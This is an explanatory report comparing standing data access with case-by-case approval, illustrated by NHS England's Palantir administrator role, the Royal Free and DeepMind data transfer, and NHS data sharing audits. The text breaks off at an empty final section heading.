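# Standing access and case-by-case approval as ways to oversee AI data pipelines

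## Standing access, case-by-case approval and what control means

Standing access and case-by-case approval are two ways of deciding who may use sensitive data. With standing access, permission is granted once and covers many uses until it expires or is withdrawn. With case-by-case approval, users need new permission each time, whether for a dataset, a project, a single query or a single action. Organisations face this choice whenever they feed personal records into software, including software that trains AI models on those records or lets AI systems act on them.

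An engineer who maintains a hospital's data pipeline, the chain of programs that moves patient records from the wards' computers to the people and systems that analyse them, may have to fix a broken feed at two in the morning. With standing access to every dataset, the engineer can start at once, but an engineer who must apply for each dataset has to wait for someone to read the application, and that person may be asleep. Standing access also lets the engineer open a neighbour's records without anyone's approval. NHS England, which runs the health service in England, faced much the same choice in 2026. It set up an administrator role for some outside staff because applying for each dataset had become "too inconvenient", according to a briefing note reported by The Next Web (2026).

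### Where permission comes into a pipeline

Most AI data pipelines go through some version of five steps. The first is collection, such as when a nurse types a note or a scanner stores an image. The permission for this might be the patient's agreement or a law that lets the hospital keep a record. The second step is removing identifiers. A program deletes names and addresses or replaces them with codes, which leaves pseudonymised data, meaning records about individuals that someone might still be able to trace to a person. This step is not a complete safeguard, because whoever builds and repairs the program may well need to see records with the names still on. Oversight here therefore concerns a small number of people with very deep access.

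Researchers then analyse the data, or engineers train a model on it. Organisations usually ask for approval by dataset or by project at this stage. This work produces an output, such as a table, a chart or the trained model. An organisation can have a member of staff inspect each file before it leaves, which people in the field call an output check or an airlock. Finally, an AI agent, a program that uses a model to choose and carry out steps on its own, may act on the result, for example by booking an appointment or writing to a patient. A person can approve each of these actions or let the agent act without case-by-case approval.

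Approving one step in a pipeline doesn't have to mean approving the others. A research team may have approval to train a model and still need a separate decision before sharing it outside the organization. Actions also become harder to undo as data moves through the pipeline. A hospital can delete a dataset from its own server, but removing one patient's record from a trained model is much harder, and the hospital can't take back a letter it has already sent.

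### A scale with two dimensions

Standing access and case-by-case approval are two ends of a scale, along which permissions vary in scope and duration. Scope runs from everything, through a dataset, a project and a query, down to a single record. Duration can vary independently of scope. A doctor might have permission to open one clinic's records for as long as the job lasts, while an engineer might get access to every table in the hospital's database for one hour to fix a fault. The doctor has standing access and the engineer went through an approval, yet the engineer could do more damage in that hour than the doctor could in a year.

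Many real arrangements fall between standing access and case-by-case approval. NHS England's *Response to the National Data Guardian's request* (2026) describes 33 engineers from various suppliers whose access covered only specific datasets and tasks, for a limited time. They didn't apply for each query.

There is also the matter of what has to happen before the door opens, and here the best account is half a century old. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), a tutorial on computer security, used the word "prescript" for a rule that someone must follow before getting access, so that human judgement has a chance to come in. They listed five possibilities:

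1. Nothing happens and the request goes through.
2. The computer logs who made it.
3. The request waits a day, as a cooling-off period.
4. It waits until a second person makes the same request.
5. It waits for a signal from one designated person, rather like a court order.

They were thinking mainly of changes to the list of who may see what, though they noted that a system could apply a prescript to every access. A log entry or a day's delay is a weaker control than approval but stronger than unchecked access, and either could take little effort.

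Saltzer and Schroeder also held that a computer should check every access to every object for authority, a principle they called complete mediation. A program does this by looking up a name on a list, which it can do a million times a day against a permission that somebody granted last year. This differs from per-query approval, in which someone allows or refuses each query or action individually. A pipeline can therefore have both complete mediation and standing access. Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted systems that keep using an old answer after the list has changed.

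### Consent, authorisation and the principal

Consent is agreement by the person the data is about, while authorisation is permission from an organisation that holds the data. They are easy to confuse because both involve somebody saying yes. When a health body approves access dataset by dataset or project by project, an official or a committee usually makes the decision. In most such schemes nobody asks the patient, so adding more approvals does not add consent.

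The National Data Guardian, Nicola Byrne, who independently advises the health and care system in England on its use of data, gave some of the reasons for this in a June 2026 statement. A patient whose GP refers them to a hospital would not expect the doctor there to ask permission before opening their record, because agreement is part of seeking care. The health service also uses information to run its services safely without going back to each patient. Consent matters more when an organisation relied on it to collect the data. According to the NHS guidance *Follow the 8 Caldicott Principles*, such an organisation would normally need new consent before using the data for something else.

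When an official approves access instead of the patient, the party the official acts for is usually called the principal, meaning the person or body whose instructions and interests should govern the use of the data. For medical records, this is primarily the patient. It can also be the hospital as data controller (in data protection law, the body that decides why and how to use personal data), which gives instructions to a data processor such as a software supplier. For an AI agent that reads someone's email, the principal is the user. Computer scientists use the word for nearly the opposite party. In Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary, a principal is the entity that receives authorisations, which would be the engineer rather than the patient.

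Often there are several principals, and they want different things. The hospital wants the pipeline running. A patient wants that too on the day of an operation, but on other days might prefer that fewer people could read about an old psychiatric admission. The user of an email assistant may be happy for it to go through the whole inbox, but much of the inbox was written by other people, who weren't asked. The National Data Guardian's *NDG annual report 2024-25* (2025) called full consensus on data unlikely and described balancing people's control over their data against the practical needs of running health services. Any claim that a design "keeps control" should therefore specify who has that control, because a hospital can control its supplier while its patients have no control at all.

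### Four tests of control

For the principal, control means being able to know who has access and why, refuse a use beforehand, detect misuse afterwards, and withdraw access effectively. Each of these abilities can be checked.

Knowing comes first because the rest depend on it. A patient can't object to a use that nobody disclosed. Even England's official adviser has lacked accurate information. Byrne, the National Data Guardian, reviewed the data protection impact assessment (the document in which a controller records who will use personal data, how, and with what safeguards) for a national data platform. NHS England had stated there that only NHS staff would see identifiable information, but Byrne's office later learned that some contractors' staff could see it too. Individual patients know even less. In *NHS England has sided with creeps against their victims (again)*, the campaign group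 medConfidential complains that the health department considered telling people when hospitals and other care settings open their GP record, and decided against it. The title is hostile, but the complaint is fair on this test because without such a notice, patients can't easily tell when someone has opened their record without good reason.

A refusal has to come before the data is used. Patients in England have a national data opt-out, but the National Data Guardian explained that it covers only secondary purposes such as research and planning, and doesn't stop anyone using data to support the patient's own care. Case-by-case approval gives someone a chance to refuse, though it is usually the controller who gets that chance.

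Detecting misuse requires an audit log, which records who did what with the data and when, and a person to read the log. Sherwood Forest Hospitals' *Confidentiality Audit Policy* (2025) gives senior staff overall responsibility for auditing access. They include the Caldicott Guardian, the person each NHS organisation must appoint to protect the confidentiality of patient information. Assigning this responsibility does not ensure that these staff have time for the work.

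The ability to withdraw access is the one people most often take for granted. Saltzer and Schroeder described the problem of an owner revoking access to a file while someone is using it. Letting the user finish may be unacceptable if the owner has just realised that the contents are sensitive, but cutting the user off may seriously harm the work. They also described a design in which the processor keeps its own copy of a permission to save time, so taking a name off the access list doesn't affect a program that is already running. Revoking a permission also doesn't bring back data that has left the system. Their example was a taxpayer who gives income details to an adviser and doesn't want the adviser to pass them to a mailing-list firm. In 1975, computer systems that could enforce such a wish were rare, and their mechanisms were incomplete.

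### The argument for asking each time

The classic case for narrow permissions is the principle of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They argued that this limits the damage from an accident or error, and that if someone misuses a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to examine. Their example was the military rule of "need-to-know".

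Health care in England has eight principles for the use of patient information. A committee under Fiona Caldicott recommended six in 1997, a review added a seventh in 2013, and the National Data Guardian added an eighth in 2020. Under the first four of *The Caldicott Principles* (2020), an organisation must justify each purpose, use confidential information only when necessary, use the minimum, and give access only to those who need it, "and then only to the items that they need to see". The next two require staff to know their responsibilities and organisations to comply with the law. Principle 7 makes the duty to share information for a patient's own care as important as the duty to protect confidentiality. Principle 8 says patients should not be surprised by how anyone uses their information or by what choices they have.

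All this partly supports approving each request. But least privilege concerns how much a permission covers, and doesn't by itself determine how often anyone should have to ask. If a hospital can list in advance exactly which tables an engineer needs, it can grant access to those tables for a year and satisfy least privilege. Caldicott's Principle 1 even provides for "continuing uses", as long as a guardian reviews them regularly. Asking each time is most useful when nobody can write the list in advance, because the organisation learns what the job needs from the requests.

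The case for approval is stronger for people near the top of a hierarchy of permissions. An administrator can grant themselves access to anything below them, and Saltzer and Schroeder objected that nothing in such a scheme checks the use of that power. They thought ordinary institutions do better. In some, a manager who wants to open an employee's locked cabinet has to get the key from the security office, which leaves an entry in a logbook.

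### The argument for leaving access in place

One argument for standing access is speed. When the National Data Guardian (2020) consulted on the Caldicott Principles, 88 members of the public took part in focus groups. Many of them wanted staff to share information on a need-to-know basis, and some wanted that need judged case by case. But one participant did not want an emergency doctor "to have to fill out a load of paperwork" before seeing the records, and many worried that the health service was already too cautious about sharing. These views seem to me to concern different situations rather than contradict each other, since people were more willing to give the full picture to medical staff than to administrative staff.

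Pipelines break at night and at weekends, and a clinic that depends on a feed can't always wait for the approvals desk to open.

Then there is attention, which I take to be the hardest of these to fix with money or better forms.

Someone who must review dozens of requests a day, nearly all of them fine, tends to start approving them without reading, a problem known as approval fatigue. Saltzer and Schroeder described a related principle, psychological acceptability, which holds that protection must be easy enough that people routinely apply it correctly.

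### A small model

Some arithmetic helps to show when asking beforehand is worth the trouble. The numbers below are illustrative and come from no real system.

Suppose people make N requests, a share m of them improper. Under case-by-case approval, a reviewer catches a share c of the improper requests, so N × m × (1 − c) improper uses get through. Under standing access, nobody blocks improper uses, so all N × m happen. An auditor later samples a share s of the log and recognises misuse with probability d, so the auditor finds a share s × d of the improper uses.

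Suppose there are 1,000 uses (N) and 1% of them are improper (m), which makes ten improper uses. Assume that an attentive reviewer catches 60% of improper uses and a tired one catches 10%. Assume also that an auditor reads 20% of the log and recognises half the misuse in that part, and so catches 10% of all misuse.

| Design | Stopped beforehand | Take place | Found afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
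| Approval, attentive reviewer (c = 60%) | 6 | 4 | no audit |
| Approval, tired reviewer (c = 10%) | 1 | 9 | no audit |
| Standing access with audit (s = 20%, d = 50%) | 0 | 10 | 1 |

With a tired reviewer, approval stops one improper use and the audit finds one. These results are equally valuable only if the hospital can undo all the harm after discovery. If r is the share of the harm it can undo, approval leaves less harm behind whenever c is greater than s × d × r. When r is 1, the reviewer has to catch more than 10% of improper uses to beat the audit, and the tired reviewer only matches it. When the harm is irreversible, for example because someone has published the records, r is 0, and a reviewer who catches any improper uses does better than the audit.

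Case-by-case approval also takes more reviewer time than auditing. If each request or log entry takes ten minutes to judge, approving all 1,000 requests takes about 167 hours and auditing 200 entries takes about 33, a difference of about 133 hours. For irreversible harm, an attentive reviewer prevents six improper uses in that extra time, or one per 22 hours, while a tired reviewer prevents only one. In practice, a tired reviewer probably spends seconds on each request, which is how c fell in the first place, so 133 hours is too high for them, but people still have to wait for approval. If reviewers also wrongly refuse 5% of the 990 proper requests, about 50 people can't do their jobs.

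The model is crude in other ways. It treats m as fixed, but some people may not try anything improper if they know a colleague will read the request. It also treats each misuse as separate. If one engineer is responsible for all ten, an audit with a 10% chance of finding each has about a 65% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Finding one may be enough to get the engineer's access removed, though possibly after all ten have happened.

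Real values are hard to find. Hospital staff who can open records as part of their job have something close to standing access. *Curiosity is not an excuse* (2026), from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, describes inappropriate access as rare among the thousands of times staff open records each day, which suggests a small m. Still, health organisations sent the ICO over 300 reports of unauthorised access between January and mid-October 2026, and it has prosecuted 16 healthcare staff in a decade, according to its *UK health sector warned to tackle medical record snooping* (2026). Those reports include only misuse that somebody noticed.

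Nobody knows how much inappropriate access goes unnoticed. For the National Data Guardian's *Understanding inappropriate access to health and care records by staff* (2026), Byrne's team spoke to health professionals and the people who manage such breaches. In an accompanying article, *The difficult reality of inappropriate access to health and care records* (2026), Byrne reported that organisations often learn of an incident only because a patient complains or a colleague spots something. Some have software that flags suspicious activity but lack the staff to follow up the alerts. In the model, s may therefore be much lower than one would expect from the software alone.

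The catch rate c is no easier to observe. Companies have measured how often users of coding agents approve the agents' requests, but an approval rate alone is little evidence of how many improper requests users catch. If m is 1%, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of requests and a reviewer who reads nothing approves 100%. To tell them apart, someone would have to deliberately insert improper requests and count the refusals.

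## NHS England's data platform: replacing dataset approvals with an administrator role

The Federated Data Platform is software that NHS organisations in England use to connect records they hold in different places and formats. To schedule an operation, for example, hospital staff may have to check one system for what the patient needs and another for a free operating theatre. In *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*, a briefing for members of Parliament, Powell (2026) describes the platform as a layer on top of existing datasets rather than one central database. Each participating hospital trust and each integrated care board, a body that plans services for an area, has its own version and is the data controller for it. NHS England runs a national version.

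The software comes from Palantir, an American company that also works for defence and intelligence agencies. A consortium led by Palantir won the contract in November 2023, for up to £330 million over seven years. According to NHS England's *Contract explainer*, the term began in March 2024, and NHS England initially committed to only the first three years, to March 2027. Palantir is the data processor and may not use patient records for its own purposes, but this restriction does not determine how many of its staff can see them.

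### Where the names are still on the records

The dispute of 2026 concerned one part of the platform, the National Data Integration Tenant (NDIT), where records arrive before anyone removes the identifiers. NHS England runs over 400 national data collections, and hospitals send data to them through more than 25 different mechanisms. It wants NDIT to replace most of these. NHS England's *FDP Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2026), which officials approved in July 2025 and published the following January, describes the route a record takes:

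1. A hospital sends its data to an outer area of NDIT, by file upload, web form or automatic transfer. It can see its own submissions there but not those of other hospitals.
2. Software moves the data to an inner area, into a separate workspace for that dataset.
3. Programs reject faulty records, match each patient against an index of names and addresses, and add calculated details such as the length of a hospital stay.
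4. When the data is ready to leave, a tool run by another company, IQVIA, replaces the identifiers where the next use requires it. Analysts elsewhere then work on the pseudonymised version.

Engineers call the contents of the inner area "clear data", meaning confidential patient data. Depending on the dataset, it can include a patient's diagnoses, sexual life, religion and genetic data. The index also keeps patients' old addresses. NHS England noted that a record might show that a patient was in prison at a particular time.

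In mid-2026 NDIT held only a few datasets in identifiable form, including one on cancer waiting times and one on virtual wards, which provide hospital care at home. But anyone with wide access to the inner area could see identifiable data that analysts later in the pipeline weren't supposed to see, and NHS England planned to put far more data through it.

### One approval in place of many

Under the old rules, anyone working in NDIT had to make a Controlled Data Access request for each dataset, according to The Next Web's *NHS England gives Palantir contractors broader access to patient data* (2026). In the DPIA, NHS England called its process for internal users "Clear Data Access", which is probably the same process.

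An engineer also needed permission to access NDIT. Under interim rules in the DPIA, the senior official responsible for the programme approved each person after an assistant director verified that the person's role required access. The person also needed a criminal record check and training on patients' opt-outs, and could not be working outside the UK. A few lines later, NHS England wrote that a committee reviewed and approved these people, so it isn't entirely clear who could refuse access.

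Once inside, the engineer applied for a dataset, and access controls then opened the workspace for it. Each dataset needed a separate request, but an engineer with an approved request could run any number of queries on that dataset without asking again.

The Guardian reported on 10 May 2026 that, according to a leaked briefing note, NHS England was creating an administrator role for approved outside staff. The role would give them broader permissions in a single step, in place of individual requests that were "too inconvenient". Candidates could come from Palantir or from consultancies working on the programme, and would need government security clearance and approval from an NHS England director or someone more senior. NHS England told reporters that its information governance team had approved the change and that existing legal and clinical safety rules still applied, but gave no date for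 the change. The Labour MP Rachael Maskell called the change "dangerous".

The inconvenience of the old route was a weak reason for the change in 2026, though it may become a stronger one if NDIT takes in more data. The DPIA lists nine data sources as examples of what NDIT would take in. If three administrators each had to make one request per source, they would make 27 requests, which is tedious but manageable. If NDIT one day takes in all 400 collections, the same three people would need to make 1,200.

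### The case for round-the-clock access

NHS England gave a fuller account in its response to the National Data Guardian. Three Palantir engineers had administrator access so that they could support the platform 24 hours a day, all year. They configured the platform, kept it secure and managed its platform-wide settings. Another 33 engineers from suppliers had narrower access on 15 June 2026. Some wrote code and others checked new products, such as a tool for hospitals to submit data on virtual wards.

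The number of administrators does seem to have been kept small. If three people shared the cover equally, each would be on duty or on call for 56 of the week's 168 hours.

NHS England also described its controls. Everyone with access needs government security clearance. A senior official must approve each outside administrator, and NHS England re-verifies their access every three months and removes it when they no longer need it. An NHS England team checks the logs every month. Access to NDIT doesn't give any of the 36 engineers access to the rest of the platform.

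This account is hard to reconcile fully with the leaked note. The note described a role that staff of several companies could hold to avoid repeated requests, while NHS England described three people from one company who keep the system running. Both could be accurate if the role is open to many people and only three have it. But NHS England's response doesn't mention the dataset requests, so it doesn't explain whether the reason for the role was operational need or convenience.

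The operational argument is reasonable, because an engineer dealing with a fault across the platform can't know beforehand which dataset is causing it. But changing settings and managing security don't obviously require anyone to read a patient's record. NHS England wrote that engineers "could" see patient data but would do so only for specific technical support, not routinely.

That rarity supports both standing access and case-by-case approval. If administrators seldom open records, their standing access probably does little harm, but asking for approval each time would also be a small burden, provided someone was always available to answer. NHS England could have left the three engineers with permanent control of the settings and required approval only when a repair meant opening records. It hasn't explained publicly why that wouldn't work.

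### What the documents had promised

NHS England wrongly stated in the DPIA that only its own staff would have access to identifiable data. The DPIA also names Palantir as a processor and lists suppliers' contracts among the safeguards against misuse. A careful reader could have worked out that outside companies were involved, but would still have concluded that those companies' engineers couldn't open identifiable records.

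NHS England's *System Level Security Policy (SLSP)* for NDIT, approved on 18 July 2025, contains a similar error. One question on the form is whether any external users will have administrative access, and the answer is "No".

| | Documents approved in July 2025 | NHS England's account in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can reach identifiable records | NHS England staff | NHS England staff and 36 supplier engineers |
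| Outside administrators | None | 3, all from Palantir |
| Review of access | Dataset owners check lists twice a year | NHS England re-verifies outside administrators every three months |
| Logs | Software records all user actions | A team also inspects the logs every month |

NHS England apologised for the error in the DPIA and said it had always been clear on its website that authorised supplier staff would get access for approved purposes. Preet Kaur Gill, then the minister for health innovation, also apologised to MPs in June 2026. She called it a mistake in "the language that was written about who has access", according to Digital Health News' *Health minister apologises for NHSE error on FDP data access*.

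That explanation is more plausible for an awkward sentence in the DPIA than for a one-word answer to a direct question. The "No" may have been true in July 2025 and become false when outside administrators arrived later, in which case the failure was that nobody updated the policy.

The security policy had other gaps. The risk assessment was incomplete, although according to a note on the form, staff need to do one before work begins. Someone had typed a question mark in the field for the senior official who owns information risk. In fairness, both the policy and the system it covered were first versions.

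These errors also affected the outside review. In the DPIA, NHS England listed fifteen risks and rated them all low once its safeguards were in place. None concerned an outside administrator with access across the platform. The law requires an organisation to consult the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) formally only when a high risk remains, so on these ratings NHS England did not have to. The ICO did comment on a draft, and NHS England recorded in May 2025 that it had dealt with the comments. The box for the result of a formal consultation is blank. A year later, when the press reported the administrator role, the ICO had not formally commented on whether the role called for further review.

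The incorrect DPIA had been public for four months by the time of the leak. In August 2026, its web page, NHS England's *NHS Federated Data Platform data protection impact assessment* (2026), still carried a notice that the assessment was under review and would be updated "shortly".

So NHS England could find out who had access, and it produced a count when the National Data Guardian asked, but patients had to rely on a document that was wrong.

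### Why the National Data Guardian could not confirm the need

So many people wrote to Nicola Byrne, the National Data Guardian, through a campaign called Not With My NHS Data that the office couldn't answer them individually. It published a general reply on 3 June 2026. The National Data Guardian wrote of the contractors' access, "We were not aware of this." The office asked NHS England to explain and wanted to hear promptly about any future significant change that might affect public trust.

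Byrne's office updated the statement on 28 July, after NHS England replied. NHS England had confirmed that some supplier staff could access identifiable information for technical purposes, and maintained that this was technically necessary. The National Data Guardian said that, as an independent body with no part in running the platform, it was "not in a position to independently verify that assessment".

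To verify NHS England's claim, someone would have to go through the administrators' tasks and find out which required real records. They could then test whether made-up records would do for the rest. Byrne's office has no powers to investigate or enforce, so it can't compel anyone to provide what this check would require. The ICO could attempt it, because it has legal powers to demand information.

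Byrne's July statement still strongly supports the platform's aims and warns against missing the opportunity it offers. But Byrne's office also learned from the episode how quickly confidence falls when people are surprised by who can see their data. The eighth Caldicott Principle is meant to prevent such surprises.

In October Byrne wrote to James Frith, who had taken over as minister for health innovation. The National Data Guardian's *NDG advises minister on public and professional trust in the FDP* (2026) summarises the letter. Byrne advised ministers to give trust substantial weight when they evaluate suppliers and to base decisions on clear evidence of benefits and limitations. Byrne also raised the danger of becoming locked into one supplier, but didn't recommend keeping or ending the contract.

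### Who could refuse

Under the old process, an NHS England official could refuse each time an engineer requested another dataset. With the administrator role, the official decides when appointing the engineer and again every three months. The quarterly decisions are about whether the engineer still needs the role, so no one has to consider whether an administrator should see a particular dataset, such as cancer records.

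Patients had no part in either process. NHS England mostly collects identifiable data under legal directions from the health secretary, so the collection doesn't depend on patients' consent. According to the DPIA, patients may have a right to object to some uses, and the national data opt-out may apply to some datasets. To find out whether the opt-out applies to a particular dataset, a patient would have to look up that dataset's own DPIA.

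On 3 June, Byrne's office wrote that the opt-out did not apply because the platform was then used only to support care. The office removed this passage from the July version, having decided that it was outside the scope of the issue and might have caused confusion.

Many people opted out anyway. Stanciuc (2026), in *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt*, reported that Frith, the health minister, had told MPs in September that mistrust of Palantir was driving opt-outs, which had risen by roughly 60,000 in four months. The figure doesn't show why each person opted out, but the minister had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

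If Frith was right, the opt-out doesn't do what these patients wanted. It covers only research and planning, and NHS England planned to apply it mainly as data leaves NDIT, after the record has already been in the area where the administrators work. Opting out to object to Palantir may therefore keep a record from medical researchers but not from Palantir's engineers.

### What the logs could reveal

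Gill's answer to MPs relied heavily on detection. The minister told them that the contract "means that you can audit and see who used what and for ...". The security policy provides for detailed logs of every user's actions, including the use of encryption keys, and the NHS's cyber security centre keeps copies. This is a useful precaution, because an administrator might be able to tamper with logs on the platform but would find it much harder to alter copies held elsewhere.

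The division of labour is less reassuring, because Palantir employed the administrators and was also doing much of the monitoring. On the form, NHS England named Palantir's security team as responsible for protective monitoring, which means watching for intrusions and suspicious activity. The NHS centre also monitors the system, but in July 2025 the form listed the part it would cover as "TBC". NHS England's own monthly check of the logs is therefore important.

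NHS England's response contains no results from those checks, such as how many entries staff examined, how often they asked an engineer for an explanation, or whether they found any improper use. A clean record over a year would be good evidence for the administrator role, and NHS England could publish one without naming anybody.

It is reasonable to expect the checks to work fairly well, because there are only three outside administrators and reviewers could plausibly read every entry in which one of them opened a patient's record. A hospital with thousands of staff can't check every entry. The main timing weakness is that misuse early in a month might go unseen for several weeks.

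Misuse is harder to recognise under the administrator role. When an engineer has applied for the virtual wards dataset to test a new form, their purpose is on record, and a reviewer who finds them reading cancer records can see that something is wrong. An administrator may open either dataset, so if the log shows one reading cancer records at three in the morning, the reason might be a repair or curiosity about a neighbour.

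Ending the dataset requests removed a chance to refuse access. It also weakened later audits, because reviewers lost a record of what each person was supposed to be doing. NHS England could restore much of that record by requiring administrators to cite a numbered fault report each time they open patient records. This would take perhaps a minute, and administrators could do it at night without waiting for anyone else.

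### Withdrawing access and ending the contract

NHS England can easily remove one engineer's account, and the security policy provides for removing accounts that have been inactive for three months. But when officials approved the DPIA, they still had to describe how they would remove people who changed jobs or left, and they gave themselves until November 2025 to do so. After the apology, NHS England wrote that it was reviewing permissions to reduce supplier access "wherever it is safe and practical to do so", but it set no target or deadline.

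Departing engineers are also less likely to take data with them than if it were on an ordinary server, because downloads are off by default and a leadership group must approve any exception.

Withdrawing access from Palantir as a company is much harder. NHS England could have let the contract lapse in March 2027, at the end of the first three years, as two parliamentary committees had recommended. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) names Palantir among a few large companies on which the public sector depends, and calls the government "worryingly comfortable" with this dependence.

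According to Novara Media's *UK Government to Extend Palantir's NHS Contract by Two Years* (2026), the Financial Times reported in early November that a government review had found it would be too disruptive to replace Palantir within four months. Writing for the campaign group Foxglove in *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir's NHS contract*, Hegarty (2026) objected that nobody needed to replace the company that fast, because the contract obliges Palantir to provide up to 24 months of support after it ends. If that is correct, ministers could have ended the contract in 2027 and still had until 2029 to complete the move.

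On 16 November 2026 Frith told MPs that the government would extend Palantir's NHS contract by two years, which the minister called "a bridge, not the destination" (Stan, 2026, *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*). The contract will end in March 2029, according to *WIN* (2026), an account of the announcement by the campaign group Good Law Project. *Palantir and the NHS*, by EveryDoctor, a group that opposes the contract, acknowledges that the government's reason was continuity of care. Frith didn't rule out a new bid from Palantir, which welcomed the decision.

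The government plans to start buying a replacement in the second half of 2027 and expects this to take 18 months. If it starts on 1 July, it will finish around New Year 2029, about three months before the contract ends. If it starts after September, it will finish after the contract ends. The review had judged even four months too short, so unless the 18 months include the handover, the NHS may need Palantir's support beyond March 2029. Doctors' Association UK's *Palantir* (2026) calls the extension a "missed opportunity". The association has signed a joint statement asking for an exit plan now, before anyone has chosen a new supplier.

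An exit plan would also have to cover the data. Palantir manages the systems that hold NDIT's encryption keys, and it runs the backups, which last 14 days. The contract has terms on returning or deleting data when it ends, but the security policy contains little about how NHS England would check that Palantir had deleted everything. One question on the form is whether anyone verifies and logs the disposal of data. The answer to that question and nine others about deletion is "See above", which refers to a short statement about Palantir's products and a link to the company's blog.

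## NHS data sharing agreements: the DeepMind case and the audit record

The dispute over Palantir was about outsiders working inside an NHS system. For much medical research in England, NHS England instead sends a copy of the data to a university, hospital or company, which keeps it on its own computers and may work on it for years. NHS England then oversees how the data is used mainly through a contract and an occasional audit.

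### How an agreement works

A recipient first signs a framework contract with general rules on matters such as security and incident reporting. It then signs a data sharing agreement for a particular purpose. According to NHS England's *Data Sharing Audits*, the two documents set out how the recipient may use the data, what benefits it expects, where it will store the data and who may see it, including any outside companies.

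NHS England must approve an application before it sends any data. An advisory group advises the senior official responsible for information risk on these applications, and its advice can be very specific. When MAC Clinical Research Finance applied, the group advised that only the named company could have the data, not its parent, sister or subsidiary companies (NHS England, *AGD minutes*, 2025).

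Agreements also specify where data may be stored and accessed. In one example from medConfidential's *NHS Digital Data Release Register*, Barts Health, a London hospital trust, must keep the data on its own servers, except for backups with one named company and cloud storage with another. Authorised staff may connect remotely, but the trust has to prove to auditors that the devices staff use are secure.

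Approval happens once per project, and within the project the recipient has standing access. A researcher can run any number of queries without asking NHS England. Some agreements also cover care that hasn't happened yet. Beamtree, which builds software for hospitals to compare their performance, has permission from NHS England to receive emergency care records up to April 2028.

NHS England gets another chance to refuse whenever a recipient wants to renew or change its agreement, which can happen often. UK Biobank, a large long-term health study, was on version 19.2 of its agreement when NHS England audited it in March 2025.

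Patients have consented to only some of these uses. The University of Bristol runs a research platform under two agreements with NHS England, one for people who consented and one that relies on section 251, a legal power to use confidential patient information without consent.

The approving body may change too. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Health Bill* (2026) describes a bill that would transfer NHS England's data functions to the health secretary. Other government departments receive NHS data under these agreements, so the health secretary would presumably decide on requests from fellow ministers.

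### The Royal Free and DeepMind

At the end of September 2015, the Royal Free, a hospital trust in north London, signed an information sharing agreement with Google, which had bought the AI company DeepMind the year before. It is the best-known British agreement of this kind, and it didn't go through NHS England or its predecessors. DeepMind was building Streams, a phone app to alert doctors when a patient's blood tests pointed to acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. The app used an existing NHS formula and no machine learning.

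To test whether Streams was safe, the trust gave DeepMind partial records of about 1.6 million patients. Many had come to the trust's emergency departments in the previous five years. The written limits seemed sensible, since they barred Google from using the records elsewhere in its business and required it to delete its copy when the agreement ended in September 2017.

The trust's legal basis for transferring the records was implied consent, which works for direct care, such as when a hospital doctor opens a record after a GP's referral. But in early 2017 Fiona Caldicott, then the National Data Guardian, told the trust that it had transferred the records to test an app, which is a different purpose from treating the patients.

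The Information Commissioner agreed in July 2017 and found that the trust had broken the data protection law of the time in four ways:

- A patient who had visited an emergency department would not reasonably have expected a technology company to receive the record for app testing.
- The trust had not shown that a safety test needed as many as 1.6 million records.
- Patients who didn't know about the transfer couldn't exercise their right to object.
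- The agreement did not put strong enough controls on what DeepMind did with the data.

The trust also finished its privacy impact assessment, the forerunner of today's DPIA, after DeepMind had started receiving records, when the assessment could do little to stop the transfer.

These findings were against the trust because it was the data controller and DeepMind was its processor. The trust had known who was getting the data and could have refused to share it. Its patients had neither that knowledge nor a chance to refuse. The public learned the scale of the transfer in April 2016, when New Scientist obtained the agreement and published its contents.

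The trust signed an undertaking to establish a proper legal basis, reassess the privacy risks and pay for an outside audit. The Commissioner did not fine the trust or order it to stop using Streams.

### What the audit and the courts left undecided

The trust hired the law firm Linklaters, which concluded in a report published in June 2018 that the trust's use of Streams was lawful. Linklaters examined the app as doctors were then using it, under a newer contract, but did not examine the 2015 agreement or the testing.

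There were reasons to audit the live app rather than the earlier tests. The Commissioner had already ruled on the tests, and doctors needed to know whether they could keep using the app. But the live app was the least disputed part of the project, and patients could not learn from a clean report on it what had happened to their records during the tests.

Andrew Prismall, one of the patients, then brought a data protection claim against Google and DeepMind, but dropped it after the Supreme Court made mass claims of that type much harder in 2021. Prismall's next claim was for misuse of private information, on behalf of all of the roughly 1.6 million people.

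The claim was a representative action, in which one person sues for everybody with the same interest and nobody else has to take part. Such a claim has to succeed for every member of the group on the facts they all share. Some patients' records contained intimate details, but others held little more than the fact of a visit, which some patients might have told people about themselves. The High Court threw out the claim in May 2023 because it had no realistic prospect of succeeding for every member, and the Court of Appeal upheld the decision in December 2024.

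Neither court decided whether DeepMind had misused anybody's information. In principle, a patient with a particularly sensitive record could still have sued alone, but few people would risk the legal costs for what might be a small award.

A regulator found that 1.6 million people's records had been transferred without a proper legal basis, and the finding led to a set of promises about future conduct. Patients lacked the information they needed to refuse the transfer, and they had no practical way to get a remedy as a group once it had happened.

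### The BMJ's investigation

The Royal Free case involved one hospital and one unusually famous company. In May 2022 The BMJ, a medical journal, examined more typical agreements by reviewing audit reports by NHS Digital, which released national patient data until it merged into NHS England in 2023. The BMJ found hundreds of breaches by drug companies, universities and NHS bodies, including some that auditors had classed as high risk. NHS Digital had not withdrawn access from any of these organisations.

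NHS Digital replied that it worked with recipients to put failings right. NHS England still takes this approach. It can suspend a recipient's access, require the recipient to destroy the data, or report the recipient to the Information Commissioner, but it weighs any penalty against possible harm to patient care. It also points out that breaking an agreement doesn't necessarily mean breaking data protection law or putting anyone's privacy at risk.

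The first point is fair in a single case, since cutting off a cancer study over an out-of-date document would do little to protect cancer patients. But if the same reasoning is applied every time, recipients have little reason to fear losing the data, and the power to withdraw access becomes mostly nominal. The second point is also fair, because The BMJ's count of breaches included broken contract terms as well as anything a patient would call a leak.

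### The audits of 2025 and 2026

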